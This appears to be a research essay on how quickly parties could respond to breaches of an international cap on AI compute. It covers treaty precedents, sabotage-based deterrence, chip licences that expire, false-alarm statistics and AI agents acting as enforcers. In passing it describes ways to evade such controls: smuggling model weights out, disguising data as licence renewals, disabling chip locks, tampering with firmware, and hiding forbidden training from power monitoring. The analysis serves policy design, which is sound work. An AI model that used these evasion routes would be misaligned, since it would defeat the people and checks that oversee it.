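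Washington did keep demanding, through two presidencies, that the Soviet Union demolish the radar. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered to trade it against American radars, then to turn it into an international space centre, and finally agreed to tear it down without conditions. By February 1993 the taller of the two main buildings was down from 19 storeys to five. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence, but also Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West, which no enforcer could have counted on in 1983. The Soviet planners had expected the United States to find the radar and treat it as a technicality. Neither the prospect of detection nor the response they expected deterred them, as Iklé's argument predicts.

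The treaty that Russia broke with its new missile banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to Russia Matters, a Harvard project, the State Department found Russia in violation in each of its annual reports from 2014 to 2017. The United States took five years to decide to leave the treaty, which it did in August 2019. It tested a missile of a formerly banned type 16 days later, but its army did not receive a first battery of launchers for such missiles until the end of 2022, more than three years after the withdrawal.

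Slow responses were tolerable in the last two cases because neither violation was about to give the violator a decisive advantage. One more radar was not enough for a national missile defence, and the new cruise missile added to an arsenal that could already destroy any target in Europe. An AI agreement would leave far less time to respond. The 11 months that Reagan's administration needed to choose a response would use up nearly all of the 12-month breakout time in Gan's main example.

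Governments can move much faster when they think their survival is at stake. President Kennedy learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, announced a naval blockade on the 22nd and had it in force on the 24th. He took six days to decide and two to act, even with excellent photographs, sole authority over the decision and a fleet close by. A week is therefore probably a realistic lower limit for a grave decision that leaders have not prepared in advance.

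Responses are usually slower when more parties are involved. Roberts observes that countries act against cheating only when it threatens them. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, as did East Asian countries in Iraq's. Governments that would rather not act can also dispute the evidence, and US allies had come to distrust American claims after several did not hold up. Dangerous AI might be an exception if it threatened everyone, but only among governments that believed they were at risk.

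Koch and colleagues find that the violator generally cared more about breaking the rule than the other parties did about enforcing it. They acknowledge that their sample is skewed, since they studied only agreements that somebody had violated. Cases where fear of a response stopped a government from cheating leave little evidence. They advise working out the most likely violations and the response to each before signing, so that some of the deciding would be done before delay could do harm.

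### Restarting, cutting off and destroying

The parties to an AI cap could respond to a violation by resuming their own AI development, cutting the violator off from chips and services, or sabotaging or destroying its computing capacity. The times in the table are rough estimates for parties that have prepared.

| Response | Time to take effect | Main cost to the responder | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
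| Resume one's own programme | Hours to days with working chips, years without | Both sides are racing again | Chips can stop, but new knowledge remains |
| Cut off supplies or access | Hours for chips the violator rents abroad, months or years for an embargo on new ones | Lost trade | Easy |
| Sabotage or destroy capacity | Minutes to days | Retaliation, possibly war | Rebuilding takes months or years |

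An embargo works best against a violator that is still building up its stock of chips. It stops the stock from growing but leaves the existing chips running, and 100,000 H100-equivalents can finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in under eight months without new deliveries. Embargoes also tend to erode because sellers lose money while they last. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips.

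But a response that is easy to undo can start on weaker evidence. If p is the probability that the suspicion is correct, acting is worthwhile when:

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a mistake

Suppose a response would prevent 10 units of harm. If wrongly suspending a country's access to rented chips would do 1 unit of harm, other countries should suspend it once they are 9% sure of a violation. If wrongly bombing its data centres would do 10 units, they should wait until they are 50% sure. Going from 9% to 50% may take weeks of investigation. Responders can suspend access first and use those weeks to prepare a harsher response.

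A destructive attack is quick once somebody orders it, but preparing it can take years. In June 2025, the United States joined Israel's attack on Iran's nuclear sites nine days after it began. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel, wrecked many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and it required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. A government that wants to be able to sabotage a rival's systems within hours has to break into them long before any violation and hope that nobody notices and repairs the weakness it used.

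Force can also damage the monitoring it is meant to protect. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 because it had obstructed weapons inspectors. Scher and colleagues list the bombing among the precedents for enforcing their draft AI agreement, but Koch and colleagues judge it counterproductive. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

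### Whether the ability to rebuild deters

Nuclear strategists have argued for decades about whether a threat to resume one's own programme can deter others from cheating. If all countries gave up their nuclear weapons, they would still know how to make them. The American writer Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that this knowledge could keep the peace. A country that secretly rebuilt its arsenal would gain little, because its rivals would have the factories and blueprints to rebuild theirs within weeks.

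Thomas Schelling, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict, thought a disarmed world would be more dangerous than an armed one. In a 1962 article on total disarmament and again in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he argued that countries would keep plans and equipment ready to rearm at short notice. In any serious crisis, each would fear that another had already started. Whoever finished first could threaten the rest or bomb their factories, so the safest course would be to start early.

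Whether Schell or Schelling is right depends on what the winner of a rearmament race can do before the loser catches up. If both sides need the same time to rebuild, the second finishes later by exactly its response time. Schell is right only if the second side's factories can survive that interval. Countries could make their reserve factories more likely to survive by hiding or burying them, but inspectors would then find it harder to tell a reserve from a violation.

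With AI, the reserve is compute. Suppose two rival countries hold equal stocks of chips and either could complete an intelligence explosion in 15 days. If one starts secretly and its rival takes three days to notice, decide and switch over its own chips, the rival finishes on day 18. If detection is instant but the decision takes as long as the Cuban one, the rival finishes on day 23. The violator therefore has superintelligence three to eight days before its rival, and it might use that time to disable the rival's data centres. If the explosion takes 14 hours, the violator finishes before its rival starts, under either delay.

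Reserve compute is also hard to make both quick to use and safe from attack. Chips in a powered data centre can switch to research within hours, but they are easy to find and attack. Chips in a warehouse are safer, but they need a building, electricity, cooling and a network before they can run, and fitting out a finished building normally takes about 150 days. Schell's kind of deterrence therefore suits a breakout that takes many months. As breakout time falls to weeks, a world with reserve compute looks more like the one that worried Schelling, where every party has a reason to go first.

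### Threats to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will prevent each other from winning the race to superintelligence, with or without an agreement. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their view, a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence endangers all others, whether it succeeds or loses control of the system. Its rivals will therefore sabotage the project, and a state that foresees this will not start.

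The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. The possible sabotage ranges from covert operations that spoil a training run, through cyberattacks, to missile strikes on data centres. To keep the threat stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states announce in advance which steps would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what goes on inside them. It argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position because a large AI project is relatively easy to sabotage.

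Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM has a detection deadline, because sabotage has to succeed before the rival's project does. A country can retaliate for a nuclear attack after the bombs have fallen, as long as some of its submarines survive. Those submarines also need to reach only a few cities, while the threat of sabotage has to cover every data centre that could run the project, because sabotage that misses one may achieve nothing.

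Hendrycks and colleagues treat preparing cyberattacks as a well-defined technical problem, but they classify setting thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no final solution. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Americans knew roughly what was coming and had the means to attack, so this was another failure to decide, although holding back was arguably wise.

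### Data centres as hostages

Plan A is designed to shorten the execution delay. The United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the other country keeps sending permission to continue. If either country breaks the deal, the other wipes out its computing capacity. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction (MACD).

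Unlike MAIM, this lets the attacker destroy its targets without fighting its way deep into a nuclear power. It also avoids hitting that power's homeland, which should lower the risk of nuclear war. Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host the targets. Forethought accepts that Plan A depends on MACD but doubts that it would work, for reasons that correspond to the detection, execution and decision delays.

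The paper argues that several days may be too long for detection, because the intelligence explosion could be over by then. A three-day delay would be tolerable in 2033, when an explosion would take two weeks to a month, but not in 2040 if one took only 14 hours.

Destroying the chips halfway through may not undo the progress, though, because the violator could have been copying its improved models and research results to a safe place since the first day. A model with five trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 10 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second would transfer in a little over two hours. If the monitors limited all outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take nine days. Such a limit looks like one of the cheaper safeguards, at least for data centres that can do their legitimate work with so little outgoing traffic.

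A violator could also direct millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Forethought proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse such work, but admits this is tricky because people who strengthen the equipment have to study the same weaknesses.

A violator might resist the strike by disrupting the other side's forces, flying in troops to defend its data centres, and disabling the shutdown mechanisms in its chips beforehand. Forethought suggests banning each country's military from the area around its own data centres and around the country that hosts them. This would help because a military build-up there would be a visible violation that comes before the dangerous one.

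Additional AI powers would make a breakout harder to stop. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could not stop a European breakout alone and would have to trust China to destroy the data centres within China's reach. China and Europe together could carry out an intelligence explosion that the United States could not prevent.

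Forethought is most worried by the objection that leaders may choose not to strike. Fear of retaliation prevents attacks under nuclear deterrence, but under MACD it helps the violator by discouraging the strike meant to punish it. If the United States cheats and China destroys the American data centres, the United States will destroy China's. China therefore has to choose between a race in which both countries keep their chips and a punishment in which both lose nearly everything.

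The exchange would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. In 2040 under Plan A, the United States has 1.75 times as much compute as China. Each side also keeps some chips in "cold storage", out of the other's reach, and the United States has ten times as much compute stored as China, the same ratio as in the years before the deal. If the two sides destroyed each other's compute, only the stored chips would be left. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of how compute speeds up research, American AI research would go from about 1.5 times as fast as China's to five times as fast.

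The United States would therefore improve its relative position by punishing a Chinese violation, which makes its threat more believable than China's. It might even be tempted to treat an ambiguous alarm as a violation. If both countries stored equal amounts of compute, the imbalance would disappear, but the United States would have to give up its largest advantage.

Gan's payoffs illustrate how much this matters to the victim. Suppose destroying data centres returns both countries to something as safe as a pause. If the victim still expects half of the control over what comes afterwards, it gets 2.5 minus the value of the data centres it loses. A race would give it 1.0, so it should be willing to lose up to 1.5, which is more than the value Gan assigns to survival. If it expects only a tenth of the control, it gets 1.06 before losses and should strike only if it would lose less than 0.06.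 If the violator had a long head start, a race would be worth less than 1.0 to the victim, and striking would be easier to justify.

The loss would extend beyond data centres, because a country that kept its chip factories could soon replace the chips, and one that kept its robots could soon replace the factories. Plan A therefore places factories and robots in special zones that the other side can also destroy. By 2040 these would make up most of the physical economy, so a president would have to order an attack that led to the loss of most of their own country's physical economy. Forethought expects opposition to be vastly stronger than Nvidia's lobbying against export controls. It adds that presidents change, that public support for the pause may fade, and that a few days of hesitation could be fatal.

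This is a strong objection to relying on MACD for safety, but a weaker one to its value as a deterrent, because a fairly small chance of punishment can deter a violator that would lose everything. If destruction left the violator with a payoff of 0, and an unanswered breakout were worth Gan's 3.2, a 22% chance of being caught and struck in time would be enough. If the breakout were worth 10, the chance would have to be 75%, and few governments could be that confident in a threat that would ruin whoever carried it out.

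Forethought suggests removing the hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval as the stock of compute grows. That would cut the decision delay to almost nothing, but it would also make a false alarm as destructive as a real violation.

### Who may order a response

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 shows how hard it is to give anyone the authority to act. It places an Executive Council over a technical body that runs the monitoring. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

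The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The accused country acknowledges a complaint | 36 hours |
| It explains itself | 5 days from the complaint |
| The council considers the case | No limit given |
| The accused country lets inspectors in, once the council has ordered an inspection | 24 hours |

The drafters allow five days for an explanation, half the ten allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention, and say that even five may be too long. A country with credible information can also ask the council for an inspection without going through the complaint procedure. Until inspectors arrive, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, although models would more likely be transferred out over a cable.

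The consensus rule is a larger obstacle than the deadlines. The council has to approve every challenge inspection, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Either could also prevent the council from finding it in violation, calling for sanctions or ordering it to give up chips. The two can act together within days against any other country, but in the most important case, when one accuses the other, the joint procedure works only if the accused cooperates. The Iran deal avoided this problem by making UN sanctions return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. An AI agreement could use a similar rule, for example by having inspections go ahead unless both council members object.

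Scher and colleagues deal with the deadlock by leaving the final response to each country. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies they must come after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The country that acts must publicly state what it is attacking, why, and under what conditions it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression.

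The council examines the action afterwards, so the decision takes only as long as a single government needs to make it. That government also judges the evidence alone, and if it is the United States or China, it can veto any later finding that it was wrong. The promise not to retaliate would make responding less risky if everyone kept it. But a country just caught breaking the agreement's main rule seems unlikely to keep this promise, particularly if it denies the violation.

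The drafters concede that leaving existing chips in place may make the breakout time too short for others to intervene. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, and even a response as slow as the one in the Krasnoyarsk dispute could be fast enough. The drafters kept the chips so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on strong monitoring and political will to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

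Official arrangements between the United States and China are much more modest. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could save days when an alarm has an innocent explanation, because one could ask the other directly and get an answer before its own agencies had finished debating. It would help much less against a deliberate violator, who could use the channel to stall.

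## Automatic shut-offs and false alarms

While governments argue about how to respond, the violator's chips keep running. If the chips worked only with regularly renewed permission, and the other parties hesitated or vetoed each other, the chips would stop once their permission expired.

### How an expiring licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple design called offline licensing. A manufacturer could add it to chips through firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. It works in four steps:

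1. **Licence.** A regulator issues a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain amount of use, such as 10^15 clock cycles. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge it.
2. **Metering.** The chip records the serial number, so the owner can't use the same licence twice. It then counts down the cycles as it works.
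3. **Expiry.** When the count reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.
4. **Renewal.** If it finds none, the owner has to ask the regulator, who can approve, delay or refuse.

An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so 10^15 cycles last about a week. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can deliver the file by any route. An expired licence could also slow the chip instead of stopping it, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

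Plan A uses the same principle between rivals. As Forethought describes it, American chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need them from the United States. This removes the decision delay only if each country waits for a check to clear the site before sending the message. If computers send it automatically until an official orders them to stop, the chips keep running while officials decide what to do.

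### The licence period limits the response time

If the other parties withhold renewal as soon as they detect a violation, the chips stop when the current licence expires:

response time ≤ detection delay + licence period

Suppose the other parties take three months to detect a violation and would then need another three to decide and act. With weekly licences, the chips stop at most a week after detection, so the response time falls from six months to just over three. The parties could shorten it further by withholding renewal on suspicion, before everyone accepts the finding.

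The length of a licence also determines how much computation a site can do after its last renewal. With a week's licence, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 30 times the 10^24 FLOP cap in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Licences for such a site would have to last less than 5.6 hours to keep it below the cap, while those for a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could last up to 23 days.

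Owners could get around short licences by saving unused ones. Ten weekly licences in reserve would keep a chip running for ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

Existing chips may also lack the memory for short licences. Petrie guesses that they have room for tens or hundreds of permanent entries. A chip that could record 100 licences over five years would need each one to last about 18 days, which is too long if a breakout takes two weeks. The chip could instead generate a random number for each request and accept only a licence that matches it, so it wouldn't need to record old ones.

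Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, builds this second method into the chip's circuits. The design calls for licences that last perhaps days, long enough for operators to restore a broken connection or carry the files by hand. That is acceptable if breakout takes two weeks, but if it takes 14 hours, licences would have to last a few hours at most, and a network failure lasting one afternoon could stop every chip.

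Renewing licences more often also requires more outgoing data, which a violator could use to smuggle out a model. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A keeps data centres' connections so slow that copying out a model would take decades. For a 10-terabyte model to take 20 years, a site could send no more than 16 kilobytes a second. Petrie's design needs about 10 kilobytes per chip for each renewal, so 100,000 chips would send an average of 12 kilobytes a second with daily licences and 280 kilobytes a second with hourly ones. A violator who could disguise the model as renewal requests could copy it out in 14 months with hourly licences.

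### The hardware in 2026

In 2024, Petrie thought firmware licensing could be ready within a year and a more secure version could follow in new chips within two to four years. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described chips that need an operating licence as a proposal the Center for New American Security had made in 2024.

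Companies sell software switches for stopping AI agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft has one that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work, and it can halt a single agent or a whole company's account. This helps an operator that has lost control of its own agents, but it doesn't stop one that is breaking a cap on purpose, because that operator can choose not to use the switch.

US legislation has focused on locating chips rather than switching them off. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's account that Nvidia considers this possible. Nvidia's trade association had called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

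The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill, which was not yet law, to the annual defence package.

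Drafters of AI agreements are more ambitious. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, six of which include kill switches, offline licensing or both. These six rely on hardware that manufacturers would still have to build and that rival governments would have to trust.

### Tampering and coverage

The firmware version is vulnerable to physical attack, although Petrie thinks attackers would need expensive equipment and would struggle to repeat the attack on thousands of chips. A flaw in an official firmware release could be worse, because it would unlock every chip that had not yet been patched. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences.

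Petrie's later design puts thousands of small security circuits in each chip, each controlling an essential function. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the rest of the chip. Ten thousand of these circuits would take about 0.5% of an H100's area.

Petrie mainly considers an adversary that is a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend. An agreement between states has to assume a harder case, in which the adversary is a government that holds the chips and whose own companies may have designed them. China would rely on American chips to act on its messages, so it would need to be sure that the designers had left no way to bypass them. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes fully open designs that any party can audit.

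Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If 1% of the chips had a hidden bypass, inspectors would need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one with the bypass. They would then have to recognise it among tens of billions of transistors.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, acknowledges that someone might hack or bypass such chips. Plan A therefore also puts data centres where the rival can seize or destroy them.

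Licensing covers only the chips that support it. Suppose all chips made from 2030 on support it and no older ones do. Compute in Plan A grows fivefold a year until 2033, so the older chips' share of the total would fall to 20% after one year and less than 1% after three. By Forethought's figures, the older chips could still produce an intelligence explosion in about a year, but the other parties would have far longer to respond than if the violator could use the newer chips too. This fits Kokotajlo's aim of returning both countries to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

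If the parties instead froze the number of chips, licensing would cover much less of the stock, because most of it would still be old chips. The parties would have to keep unverifiable chips switched off or, as a last resort that *How to Catch a GPU* suggests, cut power to the whole site.

### Power over the other economy

A country that can withhold renewal can shut down data centres for reasons unrelated to the cap. Kokotajlo doesn't want governments to threaten each other's compute over a tariff, and he argues that destroying it should also harm whoever does it. But withholding a message barely harms the sender unless the other side retaliates. Because the sender can easily undo a shut-off, a mistaken one is tolerable, but threatening one also becomes tempting in an ordinary trade dispute.

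Countries that import their chips would be even more exposed, because they might have no switch of their own to threaten in return. Kellerman raises this worry about the European Union in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects more generally that mutual vulnerability does not necessarily make the arrangement stable.

Dividing the authority among several countries reduces the risk of abuse but weakens enforcement. Suppose five authorities sign daily renewals, and technical faults stop each from answering one day in a thousand. If all five must sign, an innocent site loses permission about twice a year. If any three signatures are enough and the faults are independent, the site loses permission about once in 270,000 years. But under the three-signature rule, a violator that controls one authority and has two allies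 among the others can renew its own licences indefinitely.

In Plan A, each country depends on a single rival, so neither can be outvoted. Either can also stop the other's chips without giving a convincing reason.

### Nine false alarms a year

Suppose monitors check 1,000 sites every hour, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly reporting a violation:

1,000 sites × 8,760 hours × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 9 false alarms a year

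Each site would have a false alarm once every 114 years, but the whole system would have one about every six weeks.

If each alarm takes a day to review and a breakout takes 14 hours, a real violator finishes ten hours before the reviewers do. To stop it, the parties have to shut the site down before they know whether the alarm is genuine. Doing this for every false alarm would lose only about nine of 365,000 site-days a year, or 0.002% of capacity, provided that the sites can resume work afterwards.

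Most alarms would be false even with such accurate monitors. If real breakout attempts came once every 20 years, the rate in the nuclear proliferation simulation, there would be about 175 false alarms for each real one, so an alarm would have a 0.6% chance of being genuine before any review. Acting on it makes sense only if the harm prevented when an alarm is real is at least 175 times the harm done when it is false. A one-day pause easily meets this standard when the possible harm is a decisive advantage for a rival. Destroying the site might meet it too, but not if the other side would respond by destroying everything it could reach.

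One error in a million hourly checks may also be too optimistic. At the 0.1% daily rate of Kimpson's simulated power meters, 1,000 sites would average one error a day. Automatic pauses would still reduce capacity by only 0.1%, though customers would notice them.

If a faulty update to the monitoring software stopped all 1,000 sites for a day, the loss would be over 100 times a normal year's losses from separate false alarms. The shutdown would also look like an attack. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips could never run again. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the keys in several countries.

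A second sensor helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons. If two sensors each had the one-in-a-million error rate and their errors were independent, both would be wrong at the same time about once every 114,000 years. But if just 1% of the false alarms had a cause that misled both sensors, such as a power disturbance, both would be wrong every 11 years. A hostile party could also deliberately cause false alarms, to shut down a competitor or to teach reviewers to ignore the system before a real violation.

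### Why faster reactions can weaken cooperation

Quick reactions to noisy evidence can harm an agreement even if nobody makes a technical mistake. Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce proved this in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991). In their model, partners can't observe each other's effort, only a signal that depends partly on chance. They sometimes end their cooperation after a bad signal, because without that threat everyone would cheat. But bad signals also occur when everyone complies, so honest partners sometimes lose the benefits of cooperation.

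For sufficiently patient partners, the best average value of the agreement, compared with having none, is:

value of cooperation − gain from cheating ÷ (likelihood ratio − 1)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the bad signal is when someone cheats than when no one does. If the countries received Gan's payoffs in every period, cooperating would be worth 1.5 more than racing, and cheating would gain another 0.7. The agreement would then have a positive value only if the likelihood ratio were above 1.47.

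Deciding more often lowers this ratio when the bad signal is an absence of good news. Suppose reassuring reports arrive at random, averaging two a day if everyone complies and one a day if someone cheats. An hour without a report is weak evidence of cheating, because most hours pass without one in either case, but three days without a report is much stronger evidence.

| Time between decisions | Likelihood ratio of silence | Value of the agreement |
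|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.04 | None, cooperation fails |
| 12 hours | 1.65 | 0.42 |
| 1 day | 2.7 | 1.09 |
| 3 days | 20 | 1.46 |

If the partners decided every hour whether to keep cooperating, they would have to stop after so many innocent silences that cooperation would not be worth starting. They can make fewer and better-founded decisions by letting the reports accumulate for a day.

Fast reactions don't cause this harm when the bad signal is a distinct event that cheating makes far more likely, such as a broken seal. If seals break 100 times as often at sites that cheat, a break is about 100 times as likely there as at an honest site, whether the period is an hour or a day. Power meters are somewhere in between. In Kimpson's simulation, against the best method of hiding, an alarm based on five minutes of data was about 27 times as likely during forbidden training as at an honest site.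 With a full day of data, it was 870 times as likely.

The parties can't gather evidence for longer than the breakout time allows, so a three-day wait that is sensible when a breakout takes months is useless when it takes 14 hours. The theorem also assumes that a punishment hurts everyone, as a return to racing would. A short pause at one site wastes much less, so the argument applies more to how quickly the parties should abandon the agreement than to how quickly they should stop some chips.

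### The false warning of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to advise his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, although he later said he had not been certain. He reasoned that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

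Petrov could not have launched a counterattack himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them, so it is uncertain how close the error came to causing a war. The delay was useful only because it left time for evidence from a different kind of sensor, and because Petrov knew something about how a war would probably start that the satellite system did not take into account.

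### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The US market regulators' reconstruction, published that September, begins with a fund that used an automatic program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts on the future value of a stock index. The program adjusted its sales to the volume of trading, without regard to price or time.

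High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, and together the programs made the fall worse even though each was following its rules.

An automatic safeguard on the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover because buyers had returned. Some individual shares still sold for a cent or for $100,000 in the following minutes, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. From June, US exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes.

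Halts can also make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the markets twice in the first four trading days, and the government suspended it after the second closure. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could lock them in. Similarly, a party to an AI cap might rush to finish a forbidden project on its remaining licence if it expected a shut-off.

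The 2010 crash is the closer parallel for two countries that control each other's chips. If a false alarm led China's system to withhold licence messages, the American system might treat this as a breach and withhold its own. Both countries' data centres could stop within one licence period. The two governments could restore them after a telephone call, unless the systems had already launched a missile strike as the next automatic step.

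### Letting machines carry out the response

If AI systems bombed data centres without human approval, as Forethought suggests, a potential violator could no longer count on a new president's doubts or a few days of debate. But to keep the chance of a mistaken strike in ten years below 1%, a system that checked 1,000 sites every hour could make only about one error in nine billion checks. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence through operation alone would take about 3,000 years without an error. Simulated tests would be faster, but an error may come from a situation they left out, as with the sunlight in 1983.

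A violator could also use its own AIs to blind the system that decides or to make it strike somebody else. The proposal would conflict with the reported understanding between Trump and Xi on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

These objections have much less force against an automatic pause. The parties can let machines make a decision that costs a day's work at one site and keep the irreversible ones for people. One possible sequence, which Hendrycks and colleagues would have states announce in advance, is:

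| Step | What triggers it | Who decides | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or stop one site | One credible alarm | Machines | Renew the licence |
| Stop related sites and send inspectors | A second, independent sensor, or a refusal to cooperate | Officials on duty | Renew the licences |
| Impose trade penalties or longer shut-offs | A confirmed violation | Governments | Lift them |
| Destroy computing capacity | Chips that keep running without permission, after other measures have failed | Heads of government | Rebuild over months or years |

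Kokotajlo also sees destruction as a last resort, with ordinary diplomatic pressure for less threatening disputes. Letting the chips' licences lapse first can give people better evidence for deciding whether destruction is justified. An honest operator's chips stop when nobody renews their licences. If independent meters show that the chips are still running, somebody has probably disabled the lock, and an innocent explanation is much less likely than it was after the first alarm.

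The parties would have to decide what happens when a review reaches no conclusion. If the pause continued, a government could keep a rival's data centres idle by disputing every piece of evidence. If it ended automatically after three days, the violator would only have to stall until then. A reasonable compromise would restore part of the site's capacity under closer inspection. The site might then do most of its legitimate work, while a forbidden project would take longer.

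A pause gives the other parties no extra time if a violator has secretly disabled the lock on its chips. They find out when the licence expires and the chips keep running. Their leaders can still meet, check the evidence and choose a response if the breakout takes weeks, but if it takes 14 hours, they may have only a few hours left. Letting machines order the strike would then be one of the few ways to act in time. The parties could avoid that choice by limiting the number of chips before a breakout can become so fast.

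## When the parties and the enforcers are AI agents

If AI agents were the parties to a cap, they could watch and respond to each other without waiting for governments to meet. Any claim about how such a cap would work extrapolates from game theory, experiments with people and a few experiments with AI agents. These sources suggest that faster reactions make cooperation easier, but only if no party can win before the others react.

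### Which delays would shrink

Agents that think a thousand times faster than people would not respond a thousand times faster, because much of a response happens in the physical world. The times for agents are rough estimates:

| Step | What limits its speed | Time with very fast agents |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sensor data | The activity under observation | Up to a day for reliable power readings |
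| Analysing the data | Computing | Seconds |
| Negotiating and deciding | Computing, unless people must approve | Seconds, or days with people |
| Letting a chip licence lapse | The licence period | Hours to days |
| Sending inspectors or robots | Transport | Hours to days |
| Destroying a data centre | Where the weapons are | Minutes to days |
| Bringing stored chips into use | Construction | About 150 days to fit out a finished building |

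Suppose monitors need a day of power readings, governments take six days to decide, as Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis, and chip licences last a day. The response then takes up to eight days. Agents that decide in a second would cut this to at most two days, which is fast enough to stop a five-day breakout that governments would miss, but too slow to stop one that takes 14 hours. To respond within hours, the agents would need much shorter licences and would have to act on less data, which would cause more false alarms. If people had to approve the shut-off, most of the time saved would be lost.

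A violator gets faster too, so it matters which side has more physical work to do. Greater speed on both sides helps the enforcers when a breakout requires building factories or robots and the response only requires withholding a licence. It helps the violator when the breakout only requires loading new software and the enforcers have to send inspectors or missiles. A violator that secretly gains compute could also use some of it to think faster than the agents that watch it.

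### Why a shorter reaction lag helps

Suppose two agents receive payoffs continuously instead of once. As in Gan's game, each gets C while both keep to the cap, T while it cheats without a response, and R while both race. The reaction lag τ (tau), or response time, is the time from the start of cheating until the response takes effect. The agents discount the future at a rate r, because they are impatient or because the agreement might end for some other reason. A payoff that arrives τ later is worth exp(−rτ) times as much as the same payoff now.

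A cheat gets T until the response and R from then on. Cheating does not pay if the discounted average of the two is no better than C:

(1 − exp(−rτ)) × T + exp(−rτ) × R ≤ C

Solving for the lag gives:

τ ≤ ln[(T − R) / (T − C)] / r

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 0.7) = 1.15. An agent that discounts the future at 10% a year would cooperate even if the response took 11 years, but at 10% a day it would cooperate only if the response came within 11 days. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with payoffs of 1 for cooperating, 2 for cheating and 0 for mutual defection. Players who react within a second can sustain cooperation if they expect the game to last more than two seconds. If they react in a quarter of a second, they only need to expect it to last more than half a second.

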